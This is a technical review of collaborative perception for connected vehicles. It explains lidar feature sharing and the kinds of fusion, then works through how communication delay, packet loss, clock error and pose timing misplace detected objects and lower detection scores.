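# Late and unevenly delayed messages in collaborative perception between connected vehicles

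## How vehicles share what they sense

Collaborative perception combines sensor information from several vehicles or roadside units to detect surrounding objects. Its main purpose is to fill the blind spots of any single vehicle. *Collaborative Perception for Connected and Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. A person crosses the road behind a red car, hidden from an approaching blue car but in clear view of a white car in the opposite lane. If the white car sends the blue car what it has sensed, the blue car can brake for the person even though its own sensors cannot detect them. A vehicle can also miss objects that are too far away. Hu and colleagues put the range of an off-the-shelf laser scanner at about 90 m, which can be too short for a car about to move into a lane of fast traffic.

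The blue car in this example is the ego vehicle, the one that receives the messages and whose detections are of interest. The white car is a collaborator, which is any vehicle or roadside unit that sends information to the ego vehicle. The setting is called vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) when the collaborator is another vehicle and vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) when it is a fixed roadside unit with its own sensors.

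*A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 106 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to early 2024. Of these, 78 dealt with object detection and 63 relied on lidar alone, so most of the evidence concerns lidar-based detection.

### From laser points to boxes

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to the surface each pulse hit. One sweep of the surroundings yields a point cloud of about 100,000 points, each with three coordinates and a reflection strength. The points mark surfaces but don't identify objects. A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled examples, finds the objects and outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. Seven numbers define a 3D box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading (Salmane, Rivera Velázquez and colleagues,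 2023, *3D Object Detection for Self-Driving Cars Using Video and LiDAR*). A bird's-eye-view box omits the height and the vertical position and keeps the other five.

Detectors turn points into boxes through an intermediate product that is important for sharing. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that many collaborative systems still build on. It divides the ground into squares 16 cm on a side and groups the points above each square. A small network computes 64 numbers for every point, and for each of the 64, the detector keeps the largest value in each square. Every occupied square therefore has 64 numbers, however many points it contains.

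The result is a bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature map, a grid in which each cell holds numbers a neural network has computed about that patch of ground. Training determines what the numbers encode. Further layers combine neighbouring cells, and a final stage uses the result to predict boxes around objects. The overhead view suits traffic because objects keep their true size at any distance and rarely overlap. Most of the grid is empty, with about 97% of cells containing no points in the data that Lang and colleagues used.

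### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the white car and the blue car both run the system described in *V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020). When the white car's lidar completes a sweep, an onboard network turns the last five sweeps into a BEV feature map, and a second network compresses the map. The car then broadcasts the compressed map, the capture time and its own pose (position and heading) to every vehicle within 70 m.

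The blue car decompresses the map and has an immediate problem: the grid is centred on the white car and faces the other way. Both poses are necessary to fix this. Let p be a point on the ground in the white car's coordinates (metres ahead, metres to the left). Let t_w and θ_w be the white car's position and heading on a shared map, t_b and θ_b those of the blue car, and R(θ) a rotation by the angle θ. The same point in the blue car's coordinates is

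q = R(−θ_b) · (R(θ_w) · p + t_w − t_b)

The term R(θ_w) · p + t_w places the point on the shared map. Subtracting t_b and rotating by −θ_b then gives its position as seen from the blue car.

The blue car is at the origin, facing along the road. The white car is 40 m ahead and 3.5 m to the left, facing the opposite way, so θ_w is 180°. Its lidar detects the pedestrian 15 m ahead and 5 m to its left, so p = (15, 5). Rotating p by θ_w gives (−15, −5), and adding (40, 3.5) gives q = (25, −1.5), so the pedestrian is 25 m in front of the blue car and 1.5 m to the right of its centre line.

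Real systems do the same in three dimensions, with three position coordinates and three angles per pose. A feature map is a grid, and once rotated it rarely lines up with the receiver's grid, so V2VNet fills each new cell with a blend of the nearest old cells. In *OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), vehicles exchange poses first, and each collaborator moves its point cloud into the ego vehicle's coordinates before computing features. This avoids the blending, but the resulting message suits only one receiver.

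Now the blue car has two maps in one coordinate system, its own and the white car's, and it fuses them cell by cell. The simplest designs add the two sets of numbers or keep the larger of each pair. Xu and colleagues use attention, where the network learns how much weight to give each vehicle's features at each location. In V2VNet, a network compares the overlapping parts of the maps and updates the result over several rounds. In all these designs, an ordinary detector then reads boxes off the fused map, including one around the pedestrian if all has gone well.

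### Early, intermediate and late fusion

The exchange just described is intermediate fusion, in which vehicles share neural-network features. In early fusion, the collaborators send raw sensor data. The ego vehicle transforms all the points into its own coordinates and runs a single detector on the combined point cloud. In late fusion, every vehicle runs its own detector and sends only the detected boxes with their confidence scores. The ego vehicle transforms the boxes into its own coordinates and, where several overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression.

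Early fusion requires far larger messages than late fusion. On real recordings from a vehicle and roadside sensors, *Flow-Based Feature Fusion for Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports an average of about 1.4 million bytes for early fusion and about 510 bytes for late fusion. At ten sweeps a second, early fusion would need 112 megabits per second. This agrees with *SGCP* (2026), a framework for organising vehicles into sharing groups, which puts early fusion at over 100 megabits per second per link and late fusion typically under 10. Wang and colleagues assume a radio link of roughly 25 megabits per second at a range of 120 m, which is too slow for uncompressed lidar from even one neighbour.

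An uncompressed feature map can be far larger than the point cloud it came from. A grid of 70 m by 80 m in 16 cm squares, with 64 numbers per square, holds about 14 million numbers, most of them zeros. Intermediate fusion is practical because features compress so well. Wang and colleagues compressed theirs 417-fold with almost no change in accuracy, while a standard compressor shrank lidar points 33-fold. Xu and colleagues compressed their features 4,096-fold and lost about 3% in accuracy.

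Besides its tiny messages, late fusion has the advantage that cars from different manufacturers can exchange boxes freely, because a box means the same thing whichever detector produced it. Intermediate fusion, as *SimBEV2X* (2026) points out, assumes that all participants compute features with an identical network, and accuracy falls sharply when they do not. However, boxes leave out whatever the sender's detector discarded. If a parked van is barely visible to two cars from opposite sides, neither may be confident enough to report it, in which case late fusion misses it. Early fusion would pool both sets of points and might find the van.

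Most studies use intermediate fusion. Wan and colleagues counted 71 studies of intermediate fusion, 15 of late fusion, 6 of early fusion and 6 of hybrid methods. The later survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) also calls intermediate fusion the mainstream approach.

### Scoring the detections

To score a detector, researchers need a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by their combined area or volume. If a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and a predicted box of the same size sits 1 m too far forward, the overlap is 6 m², the combined area is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², and the IoU is 0.6. With an error of 2 m, the IoU drops to 0.33.

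A given position error lowers IoU much more for small objects. The template box for a pedestrian in PointPillars measures 0.8 m by 0.6 m, and an error of half a metre along its longer side reduces the IoU to 0.23, compared with 0.78 for the car. Heading errors also lower IoU, and their effect grows with distance. Wang and colleagues calculate that a box of 5 m by 2 m, rotated by 1° about a point 70 m away, has an IoU of 0.39 with the original.

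Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's output in one number. It is computed the same way for cars as for the runways in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). The evaluator ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and marks each one correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a chosen threshold. The evaluator then goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). These values form a curve of precision against recall, which the evaluator smooths by giving each recall value the highest precision reached at that recall or beyond. AP is the area under the smoothed curve. A perfect detector scores 1, which many papers write as 100.

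Suppose a scene contains four cars, A to D, and a detector returns five boxes:

| Rank by confidence | Covers | IoU | Correct at 0.3 | Correct at 0.5 | Correct at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car A | 0.85 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | car B | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | car C | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | nothing | 0 | no | no | no |
| 5 | car D | 0.35 | yes | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.3, the top three boxes are all correct, giving a recall of 0.75 at a precision of 1. The fifth box matches the last car, at a precision of 4/5, so AP@0.3 is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. At a threshold of 0.7, only the first and third boxes are correct, so AP@0.7 is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3, or 0.42. AP@0.5 is 0.75.

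AP@0.3 and AP@0.7 score the same boxes. AP@0.3 mainly measures whether the detector found the objects at all, since a car-sized box can be shifted forward by about 2.1 m and still pass. AP@0.7 measures how accurately the detector placed them, since the same box fails after a shift of about 0.7 m. A wide gap between the two scores is therefore a sign of boxes that belong to real objects but are in the wrong place, which is the kind of error that outdated information produces.

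Xu and colleagues compared the kinds of fusion in simulated traffic, as did Wang and colleagues. The figures below from Xu and colleagues are for the PointPillars detector.

| | AP@0.5, Xu and colleagues | AP@0.7, Xu and colleagues | AP@0.7, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fusion | 0.679 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| Late fusion | 0.858 | 0.781 | 0.863 |
| Early fusion | 0.891 | 0.800 | 0.885 |
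| Intermediate fusion | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.899 |

Sharing of any kind raises AP@0.7 by 18 to 21 points in both experiments, while the choice among the three kinds changes it by less than 4. The gain is largest for objects that returned between zero and six lidar points, for which Wang and colleagues found that AP improved by more than 60 points.

### The same-moment assumption

All of this assumes that the inputs describe the same moment. Fusion combines numbers because they belong to the same patch of ground, which only makes sense if the patch had the same contents when each vehicle scanned it. In the coordinate transformation above, p is where the pedestrian was when the white car's lidar swept past. The two poses account for the cars' positions and headings, but no term accounts for the pedestrian's movement after the scan. If sensor timing, processing or the radio link makes the message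 old, q is the pedestrian's position at an earlier moment. Buildings and parked cars still line up, provided each pose belongs to the right time, but everything that moves is out of place.

Wang and colleagues note that a one-second difference between frames can shift an object by 20 m. They were criticising some earlier experiments in which researchers, lacking recordings from several cars at once, took frames from different times in a single car's drive and treated them as different vehicles.

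Hu and colleagues observe that work on collaboration nevertheless typically assumes ideal conditions, including synchronous sharing. Eight of the nine simulated datasets that Wan and colleagues tabulate are perfectly synchronised, including the one on which Xu and colleagues' scores are based. V2VNet has a component that adjusts for late messages. Wang and colleagues first trained the main network on synchronised inputs, then trained this component separately on delays of at most 0.1 s.

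## Where delay comes from and what makes it inconsistent

Delays on a real radio link can far exceed the 100 ms that Wang and colleagues trained V2VNet to handle. *Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) starts from field measurements in which feature messages from three collaborators took 893 ms to reach a vehicle. At ten lidar sweeps a second, that vehicle fuses features more than eight sweeps old.

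What matters for detection is message age, the time between a collaborator's sensor capture and the moment for which the ego vehicle detects objects. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, write it for collaborator i as

Δt_i = t − t_capture,i

where t is the ego vehicle's reference time and t_capture,i is the capture time of the newest feature map it has from that collaborator. Time on the radio link is only one part of it.

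### The parts of a message's age

The white car's and the blue car's lidars both complete ten sweeps a second, but they may not finish at the same instant. Suppose the blue car's sweeps end at 0, 100 and 200 ms, and each of the white car's ends 30 ms earlier. Even if the white car's message arrived instantly, its data would be 30 ms old when the blue car fused it. This capture offset can be anything up to a full sweep. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) notes that three earlier datasets of real traffic have synchronisation errors of 30 to 50 ms between participants.

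The white car's sweep that ends at −30 ms then goes through four steps, here with made-up but plausible durations:

| Step | Duration | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: the white car computes and compresses its feature map | 20 ms | −10 ms |
| Queueing: the message waits for a free slot on the radio channel | 15 ms | 5 ms |
| Transmission: the radio sends the message | 40 ms | 45 ms |
| Waiting: the message sits in the blue car until its next sweep ends | 55 ms | 100 ms |

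The message is 130 ms old when the blue car uses it, which is the capture offset plus one full sweep. Because the blue car fuses only at the end of its own sweeps, the age is always the offset plus a whole number of sweeps. A slightly later arrival can therefore add a full sweep to the age. If transmission took 100 ms, the message would arrive at 105 ms, miss the sweep by 5 ms and be 230 ms old at its first use. The delay model of Yang and colleagues has a similar threshold, where a message with less than 11.2% of the full size arrives within the sweep it describes, while one with 11.3% arrives a whole sweep late.

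Fusion also takes time. If the blue car's network needs 50 ms to produce boxes, the message age is still 130 ms, because the boxes describe the scene at 100 ms. But the white car's information is 180 ms old by the time the blue car can act on it.

Compressing a feature map, or selecting the most useful parts of it, reduces transmission time but increases encoding time. Wu, Mo and colleagues warn that this extra processing makes the data older and can cause a vehicle to miss its deadline for a decision.

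### Freshness, lost packets and wrong clocks

Network engineers measure freshness with Age of Information, the time since the sender generated the newest update that has arrived. On a single link, it grows by one second every second until an update arrives, then drops to that update's end-to-end delay, forming a sawtooth over time (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception*). If every message takes time d and the sender transmits at intervals of T, Age of Information climbs from d to d + T and averages d + T/2. Sending more often therefore lowers the average even if the delay d stays the same.

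Age of Information equals message age when the ego vehicle fuses the newest message it has. The two differ when it fuses an older one, as in a worked example from Han and colleagues, where the ego vehicle fuses features that are 0.86 s old although an update only 0.49 s old has already arrived. *Fresh2comm* (Wu, Peng and Yu, 2025) defines Age of Information differently, as the time since the most recent packet was received. Taken literally, this definition gives an age of zero to a packet that has just arrived after two seconds in transit, although the paper's model does count computation and transmission delay.

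Packet loss is a separate problem, in which part or all of a message never arrives. The ego vehicle then has a feature map with missing regions, or only an older map. Yazgan and colleagues represent age and loss separately. Each map in the ego vehicle's stored history has an age and a flag for whether it is available, and a map that did arrive can still lack some regions. On real links, some loss becomes delay because many radios, including those in CooperScene, resend packets after a failure.

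Clock error is harder to deal with than delay. If the timestamp is right, the ego vehicle can work out a message's age by subtraction, however long the message took. The network that Yazgan and colleagues propose takes this age as an input, so it never has to predict a delay. But if the white car's clock is 50 ms fast, a message that is 200 ms old appears to be 150 ms old, and the ego vehicle can't detect the error from the message alone. Any correction for movement will then be 50 ms short.

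Han and colleagues model a clock with an offset θ and a drift rate ϖ, and correct a local time t to

t − θ − ϖ(t − t₀)

where t₀ is a common starting time. In their worked example, the ego vehicle's clock reads 10.25 s at fusion and the collaborator's timestamp reads 9.18 s, an apparent age of 1.07 s. After correction the age is 0.86 s, so 0.21 s of it was clock error.

Two vehicles can estimate the offset between their clocks by exchanging messages. The blue car sends a message at t₁ on its own clock, and the white car receives it at t₂ on its clock. The white car replies at t₃, and the blue car receives the reply at t₄. The estimate is

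θ ≈ [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

This assumes that both messages take equally long. If they take d₁ and d₂, the result is wrong by (d₁ − d₂)/2. With 60 ms one way and 20 ms the other, the error is 20 ms. Uneven delay can therefore corrupt the timestamps needed to correct for delay. Han and colleagues add a term for this asymmetry and track it with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly combines a prediction with a noisy measurement.

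Vehicles with satellite reception can avoid most clock error. Wu, Mo and colleagues locked every sensor clock in CooperScene to satellite time, using a pulse accurate to microseconds. Even without satellite time, clock error may be much smaller than network delay. Han and colleagues simulated clocks that start within 10 ms of true time, and a typical drift of five parts per million adds 18 ms in an hour.

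### How message ages vary

Delay is inconsistent when message age differs between senders at one moment or varies over time for one sender. In the example below, the blue car receives messages from the white car and a roadside unit. Each row shows the newest message the blue car has from each sender at the end of a sweep, with all times in milliseconds.

| Blue car's sweep ends | Roadside unit: capture time | Roadside unit: age | White car: capture time | White car: age |
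|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 600 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 200 |

At 500 ms, the blue car fuses a map that is 100 ms old with one that is 400 ms old. A single correction for the average age would be wrong for both. *DelAwareCol* (Ahmed, Mercelis and Anwar, 2025) therefore gives every collaborator its own delay, measured from the capture of the scene to the arrival of the features. CooperScene provides a real example of such a difference, with 0.338 MB messages taking 2.2 s when the only collaborator was the roadside unit and 1.3 s when it was another vehicle.

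The white car's message age also changes over time, from 200 ms to 400 ms and back, because the messages captured at 200 and 300 ms never arrive due to packet loss. Movement and competition for the channel have similar effects. Wu, Mo and colleagues found that throughput between vehicles fluctuated strongly because the vehicles were moving and none could occupy the channel continuously.

The gaps between received captures can also be irregular. The white car's lidar sweeps every 100 ms, but the blue car receives only the sweeps from 0, 100 and 400 ms. This matters to any method that estimates motion from successive messages, because an object that has moved 3 m between two captures is travelling at 30 m/s if they are 100 ms apart, but at 10 m/s if they are 300 ms apart. The gaps can be irregular even if the delay is constant. In this example, every message that arrives from the white car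 is 200 ms old when the blue car first uses it.

### Transmission time

Transmission is the part of message age that depends most directly on what vehicles share. Its theoretical minimum is

transmission time = S / (B · log₂(1 + SINR))

Here S is the message size in bits and B is the bandwidth of the radio channel in hertz. SINR is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, the received power of the wanted signal divided by the combined power of interfering signals and background noise. The denominator is the Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which any radio could send data over the channel without errors. Wu, Peng and Yu use this formula to simulate delays between vehicles.

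With a bandwidth of 10 MHz and a SINR of 10, the capacity is 10 million × log₂(11), or about 34.6 Mbit/s. At a SINR of 1, when interference and noise together are as strong as the signal, it falls to 10 Mbit/s.

| Message | Size | Time at SINR 10 | Time at SINR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 336 bytes | 0.08 ms | 0.27 ms |
| Sparse feature map | 0.79 MB | 0.18 s | 0.63 s |
| Point cloud | 1.38 MB | 0.32 s | 1.1 s |
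| Dense feature map | 6.45 MB | 1.5 s | 5.2 s |

The smallest message contains 12 boxes, each described by seven 4-byte numbers. The largest is a grid of 100 by 252 cells, with 64 4-byte numbers in each cell. Yazgan and colleagues use this grid size for detection on one dataset. The sparse map contains about 12% of those cells.

Distance and interference determine the SINR. In the model of Wu, Peng and Yu, received power falls with the cube of distance. Suppose the white car is 50 m from the blue car, and an unrelated vehicle 108 m from the blue car transmits on the same channel at the same power. If background noise is negligible, the SINR is (108/50)³, or about 10. If the white car moves to 108 m away, the SINR falls to 1, and the sparse map takes 0.63 s instead of 0.18 s. At ten sweeps a second, the map then arrives after seven sweeps instead of two. Two collaborators at those distances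 could also differ by five sweeps at the same moment. Wu, Peng and Yu report simulated delays from a few milliseconds to several seconds. Some methods try to narrow this spread by dividing transmit power between vehicles.

A weak signal also causes more packet errors, so the data rate falls more steeply. Han and colleagues account for this by multiplying the capacity by the share of packets that arrive intact. In their simulation, with a bandwidth of 1.8 MHz, a SINR of 10 gives about 6.1 Mbit/s. At a SINR of 4, half the packets fail and the rate is 2.1 Mbit/s.

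All the times in the table are idealised figures for uncompressed messages. The 417-fold compression of Wang and colleagues would cut the time for the dense map to less than 4 ms at a SINR of 10. Real radios would take longer to send a message of the same size, because they don't reach the Shannon capacity and have to share the channel, add headers and resend failed packets.

### Measured delays

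Field data are scarce. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Collective Perception* attributes the reliance on simulation to the cost and difficulty of large field tests.

Papers in this literature repeatedly cite an average latency of about 131 ms for LTE-V2X, vehicle communication based on 4G cellular technology. This figure omits a term that depends on the communication period. Ahmed and colleagues give the full average as "498 communication periods plus 131.30 ms". *Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* (2022) uses the same expression and cites *Latency of Cellular-Based V2X* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017). Lee and colleagues based their results on analysis and system-level simulations rather than road measurements, and they divided latency into a part proportional to the radio's transmission time interval and a part independent of it.

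The 498 periods and the 131.30 ms are probably those two parts. If so, the total is about 629 ms at the usual LTE interval of 1 ms, and quoting 131 ms alone leaves out most of the delay. Lee and colleagues propose shortening the interval to a single radio symbol, about a fourteenth of a millisecond, which on the same reading would reduce the total to about 167 ms. Both totals are averages, so they don't show how much the delay varies.

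Vehicles that use LTE can also communicate directly, without a base station. According to the trade publication Automotive Testing Technology International, this lowers latency because the vehicles do not need to establish a network connection first.

Even so, feature maps can take seconds to arrive. For CooperScene, Wu, Mo and colleagues equipped three vehicles and a roadside unit with commercial radios for C-V2X, the cellular standard for vehicle communication. The radios follow Release 14 from 3GPP, the body that sets cellular standards, and use a 20 MHz channel. The table shows how long it took to deliver one frame of data for each of four fusion networks.

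| Network | Size per sender | From one vehicle | From the roadside unit | From two vehicles | From all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 10 MB | 64.0 s | 64.3 s | 72.8 s | 107.4 s |
| CoBEVT | 0.5 MB | 2.4 s | 2.7 s | 9.0 s | 12.4 s |
| V2X-ViT | 0.338 MB | 1.3 s | 2.2 s | 7.0 s | 10.0 s |
| CoSDH | 0.0595 MB | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | 0.60 s | 0.89 s |

For V2X-ViT, a second vehicle doubles the data but makes delivery take more than five times as long. Wu, Mo and colleagues attribute such increases to contention for the channel. Dividing data size by delivery time gives rates from 0.6 to 2.2 Mbit/s across their tests, whereas the Shannon capacity of a 20 MHz channel at a SINR of 10 is about 69 Mbit/s. The formula is useful for showing how size and distance affect delay, but it can therefore underestimate the delay by a factor of 30 or more.

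The CoSDH times, on which Yang and colleagues base their 893 ms, grow in exact proportion to the amount of data, at 1.6 Mbit/s. This suggests that they reflect one average rate. If so, they don't show the variation that Wu, Mo and colleagues observed on the same radios.

Smaller messages do not remove the variation entirely. In another test, each vehicle sent only a thinned set of lidar points from inside the true object boxes, which kept the data below the link's capacity. Latency and packet loss still fluctuated, and detection was still worse than with an unlimited network. CooperScene does not record how the radios scheduled their transmissions, so it is hard to trace a particular delay to its cause. *SEE-V2X* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier dataset by several of the same researchers, does include scheduling and resource allocation, for traffic that imitates common vehicle applications.

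### What the standards require

The European standards body ETSI defines a collective perception message, in which a vehicle or roadside unit lists the objects it has detected. This corresponds to late fusion. According to *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication with Multiple LED Transmitters* (2026), a sender must generate a message every 100 to 1,000 ms, nominally every 100 ms. For safety-critical uses, it must transmit the data within 100 ms of generating it.

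These rules permit considerable inconsistency. If a sender transmits every 100 ms and uses the full 100 ms allowance, Age of Information reaches 0.2 s before each new message arrives, not counting time on the radio link. At an interval of 1,000 ms, it reaches 1.1 s. Two collaborators can therefore both comply while one's information is almost a second older than the other's.

Boxes can realistically be sent within 100 ms. The visible-light study applied that limit to its link, in which LEDs flash data to a camera, and delivered 288 bytes in time, enough for about ten boxes. But none of the fusion networks that Wu, Mo and colleagues tested over C-V2X could deliver a frame of features within 100 ms.

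## How a late message misplaces objects

The position error from a 100 ms old message depends on the object's speed. A parked car is still where the collaborator detected it, but a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) has moved 2.5 m, more than half its length.

An object moving at a steady speed v covers a distance v · Δt during a message age of Δt. Unless something corrects for this movement, the message places the object

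d = v · Δt

behind its true position. The relevant speed is the speed over the ground, because the coordinate transformation already accounts for the movement of the connected vehicles. A car that keeps pace with the blue car at 25 m/s is out of place by the same 2.5 m as an oncoming car at that speed, although it hardly moves from the blue car's point of view.

### From displacement to a failed detection

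Suppose a box has exactly the right size and heading, and its only fault is that it sits d too far back. If the object has length L, the old box and the true box share a length of L − d and together span L + d. Their widths and heights are equal and cancel out, so

IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

A box therefore passes an IoU threshold of k if d is at most L(1 − k)/(1 + k). For a 4.5 m car, the limit is 0.79 m at an IoU of 0.7, 1.5 m at 0.5 and 2.42 m at 0.3. Dividing this limit by the object's speed gives the message age beyond which the detection fails. The pedestrian calculations below use the 0.8 m template length from PointPillars.

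| Object | Speed | Fails IoU 0.7 after | Fails IoU 0.5 after | Fails IoU 0.3 after | No overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in town | 10 m/s | 79 ms | 150 ms | 242 ms | 450 ms |
| Car on a fast road | 25 m/s | 32 ms | 60 ms | 97 ms | 180 ms |
| Pedestrian walking | 1.4 m/s | 101 ms | 190 ms | 308 ms | 571 ms |
| Pedestrian running | 3 m/s | 47 ms | 89 ms | 144 ms | 267 ms |

These limits depend only on how long an object takes to travel its own length. The box fails the 0.7 threshold after 18% of that time, the 0.5 threshold after 33% and the 0.3 threshold after 54%. A walking pedestrian's box therefore fails slightly later than that of a car in town, even though it is much smaller.

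The table also shows why strict scores drop sharply before loose ones do. When a message is between 79 and 242 ms old, the box of a car moving at 10 m/s counts as correct for AP@0.3 but as a false detection for AP@0.7. As delay grows, the boxes of fast cars fail the AP@0.7 threshold first, followed by those of slower cars, at ages where AP@0.3 has barely changed.

Real detectors behave roughly this way. In *Robust Real-time Multi-vehicle Collaboration on Asynchronous Sensors*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their own system, RAO, with AutoCast, an early-fusion system. AutoCast merges late lidar points as they are, while RAO first moves them to where they should be by now. AutoCast produced more boxes with an IoU of 0.2 to 0.5 than RAO, and fewer with 0.7 to 0.9. The two systems also share different parts of the scene, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Han and colleagues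 likewise found that a delay of seven frames hurt accuracy most at the 0.7 IoU threshold.

The calculation is idealised because detectors make errors even on fresh data. If the detector places its box for the car in town 0.3 m too far back, the detection falls below the 0.7 threshold after 49 ms instead of 79 ms. If the box is 0.3 m too far forward, the delay first cancels the error, and the limit rises to 109 ms.

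The effect of a delay also depends on the scoring rule. The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2019) matches boxes to objects by the distance between their centres, partly because a small position error can reduce the IoU of a pedestrian or bicycle to zero. It uses a limit of 2 m when measuring the remaining errors of matched boxes. With that limit, the car in town would no longer match after 200 ms, and the walking pedestrian after 1.4 s.

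### Sideways movement and turning

If the displacement is across the box instead of along it, the width replaces the length in the formula. A half-metre shift along a 4.5 m car gives an IoU of 0.8, but the same shift across its 2 m width gives 0.6. The IoU falls below the 0.7 threshold once the sideways shift exceeds about 0.35 m.

Cars mostly move along their own length, so delay alone causes little sideways displacement. A car that changes lanes might drift sideways at 1 m/s, or 0.1 m in 100 ms. Large sideways errors are more likely to come from a wrong pose. Turning adds a heading error. A car driving around a bend with a radius of 10 m at 5 m/s covers 1.5 m in 300 ms and turns by about 9°. The old box then has an IoU of 0.46 with the true one, compared with 0.50 on a straight road.

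### Moving objects and wrong poses

Parked cars stay in place only if each pose belongs to the right time. With a capture time s and a detection time t, the coordinate transformation becomes

q = R(−θ_b(t)) · (R(θ_w(s)) · p + t_w(s) − t_b(t))

The white car's pose must be from the time of capture, and the blue car's pose must be current. *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) corrects only the regions that seem to contain objects, so it relies on the background staying in place.

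Suppose the blue car instead combines a 130 ms old scan with the white car's newest pose. If the white car is driving at 10 m/s, the entire scan, including buildings, shifts 1.3 m in the white car's direction of travel. A parked car facing the same way has an IoU of 0.55, the same as a moving car whose position is 130 ms out of date.

The opposite mistake is to use the blue car's old pose. This can easily happen when collaborators convert their point clouds to the ego vehicle's coordinates before computing features, because the ego vehicle keeps moving while the features are on their way. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) calls the result global misalignment and corrects it by rotating and shifting the received features to match the ego vehicle's current pose. A separate component handles local misalignment, which comes from the objects' own movement.

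Without the global correction, each object's position error is its velocity relative to the ego vehicle times the message age. If the blue car drives at 10 m/s and the message is 130 ms old, a parked car appears 1.3 m too far ahead and an oncoming car at 10 m/s appears 2.6 m too far ahead. A car in front that matches the blue car's speed appears in the right place because the two errors cancel.

Rotation is worse because its effect grows with distance. If the blue car is turning at 20° per second, a pose that is 100 ms old is wrong by 2°. This shifts a parked car 1.4 m sideways if it is 40 m away. If that car faces the blue car, its IoU drops below 0.2.

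Sun, Huang and Cao (2026), in *CoMET*, isolated the effect of pose timing in simulated traffic. They fused boxes from messages with no delay, but used an ego pose from the wrong moment. A 50 ms timing error reduced AP@0.7 from 85.1 to 77.7, and a 150 ms error reduced it to 68.6.

Poses can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to time, such as poor satellite positioning or imprecise calibration of a roadside unit. On V2X-Seq, a dataset of real recordings from a vehicle and roadside lidars, Sun and colleagues found that these errors mattered more than delay. With the poses that would be available while driving, late fusion only raised AP@0.7 from 62.2 for the ego vehicle alone to 63.2. When they shifted all the boxes in each message by a single offset taken from the dataset's annotations, the score rose to 69.5. With this correction, increasing the delay from 0 to 400 ms lowered the score by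 only 2.3 points.

This comparison probably understates the harm from delay. Sun and colleagues had already moved every box forward using an estimate of its speed, so the 2.3 points are the loss that remained after correction. They also found that the dataset's creators had used the same offsets to position the true boxes of objects that only the roadside unit could detect, which favours any method that applies those offsets.

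In principle, the ego vehicle can tell pose error from delay error by comparing its own boxes with the received ones. A translation error in the pose shifts every object in a message by the same amount in the same direction, while delay shifts each object according to its velocity and does not shift parked cars. But this comparison was impossible for 38% of the V2X-Seq messages, because they contained no object that both the ego vehicle and the sender had detected.

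Delay can be mistaken for a pose error even when the sender and receiver detect the same objects. Suppose the only two cars they both detect are travelling in the same direction at 10 m/s, and the message is 150 ms old. Both boxes are 1.5 m too far back, exactly as they would be with a pose error. Shifting the whole message forward would fix these two cars but push every parked car 1.5 m out of place. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this confusion when they estimated the offset from single messages. The typical error was 0.48 m without delay and 0.61 m at 400 ms.

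### The same error in each kind of fusion

In early fusion, the merged point cloud contains the surfaces of a moving car in two places. In Zhang and colleagues' example with lidar points from two vehicles, the two sets of points on a car were about 10 cm apart when the scans were 20 ms apart. At 120 ms the gap was about 1.6 m, and the detector put its box in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that AutoCast's points could be almost 300 ms old in the worst case, long enough for a car at 60 km/h to move 5 m, completely clear of its old position.

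When two vehicles scan opposite ends of a car, delay changes the car's apparent length. Suppose the passing car has length L and moves a distance d during the delay. If the blue car scans the front and a late message supplies the rear, the combined points span L + d. If the late message supplies the front instead, they span L − d. A box that fits these points exactly still has one end in the right place, so its IoU is L/(L + d) or (L − d)/L. For a 4.5 m car displaced by 1.3 m, that is 0.78 or 0.71, compared with 0.55 for a box of the right length shifted by the same distance. Stretching or shortening the car can therefore reduce IoU less than shifting it, although a network trained on well-aligned points may not fit its boxes to the distorted points exactly.

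In intermediate fusion, a late message makes the features of one car occupy two patches of the grid. With 16 cm cells, a displacement of 1.3 m puts the patches about eight cells apart. If the fusion step keeps the larger of each pair of numbers, both patches remain, and the detector may output two boxes or one box in between. The late map also contains the features of empty road at the car's current position, and adding these to the ego vehicle's own features may weaken the evidence for the car.

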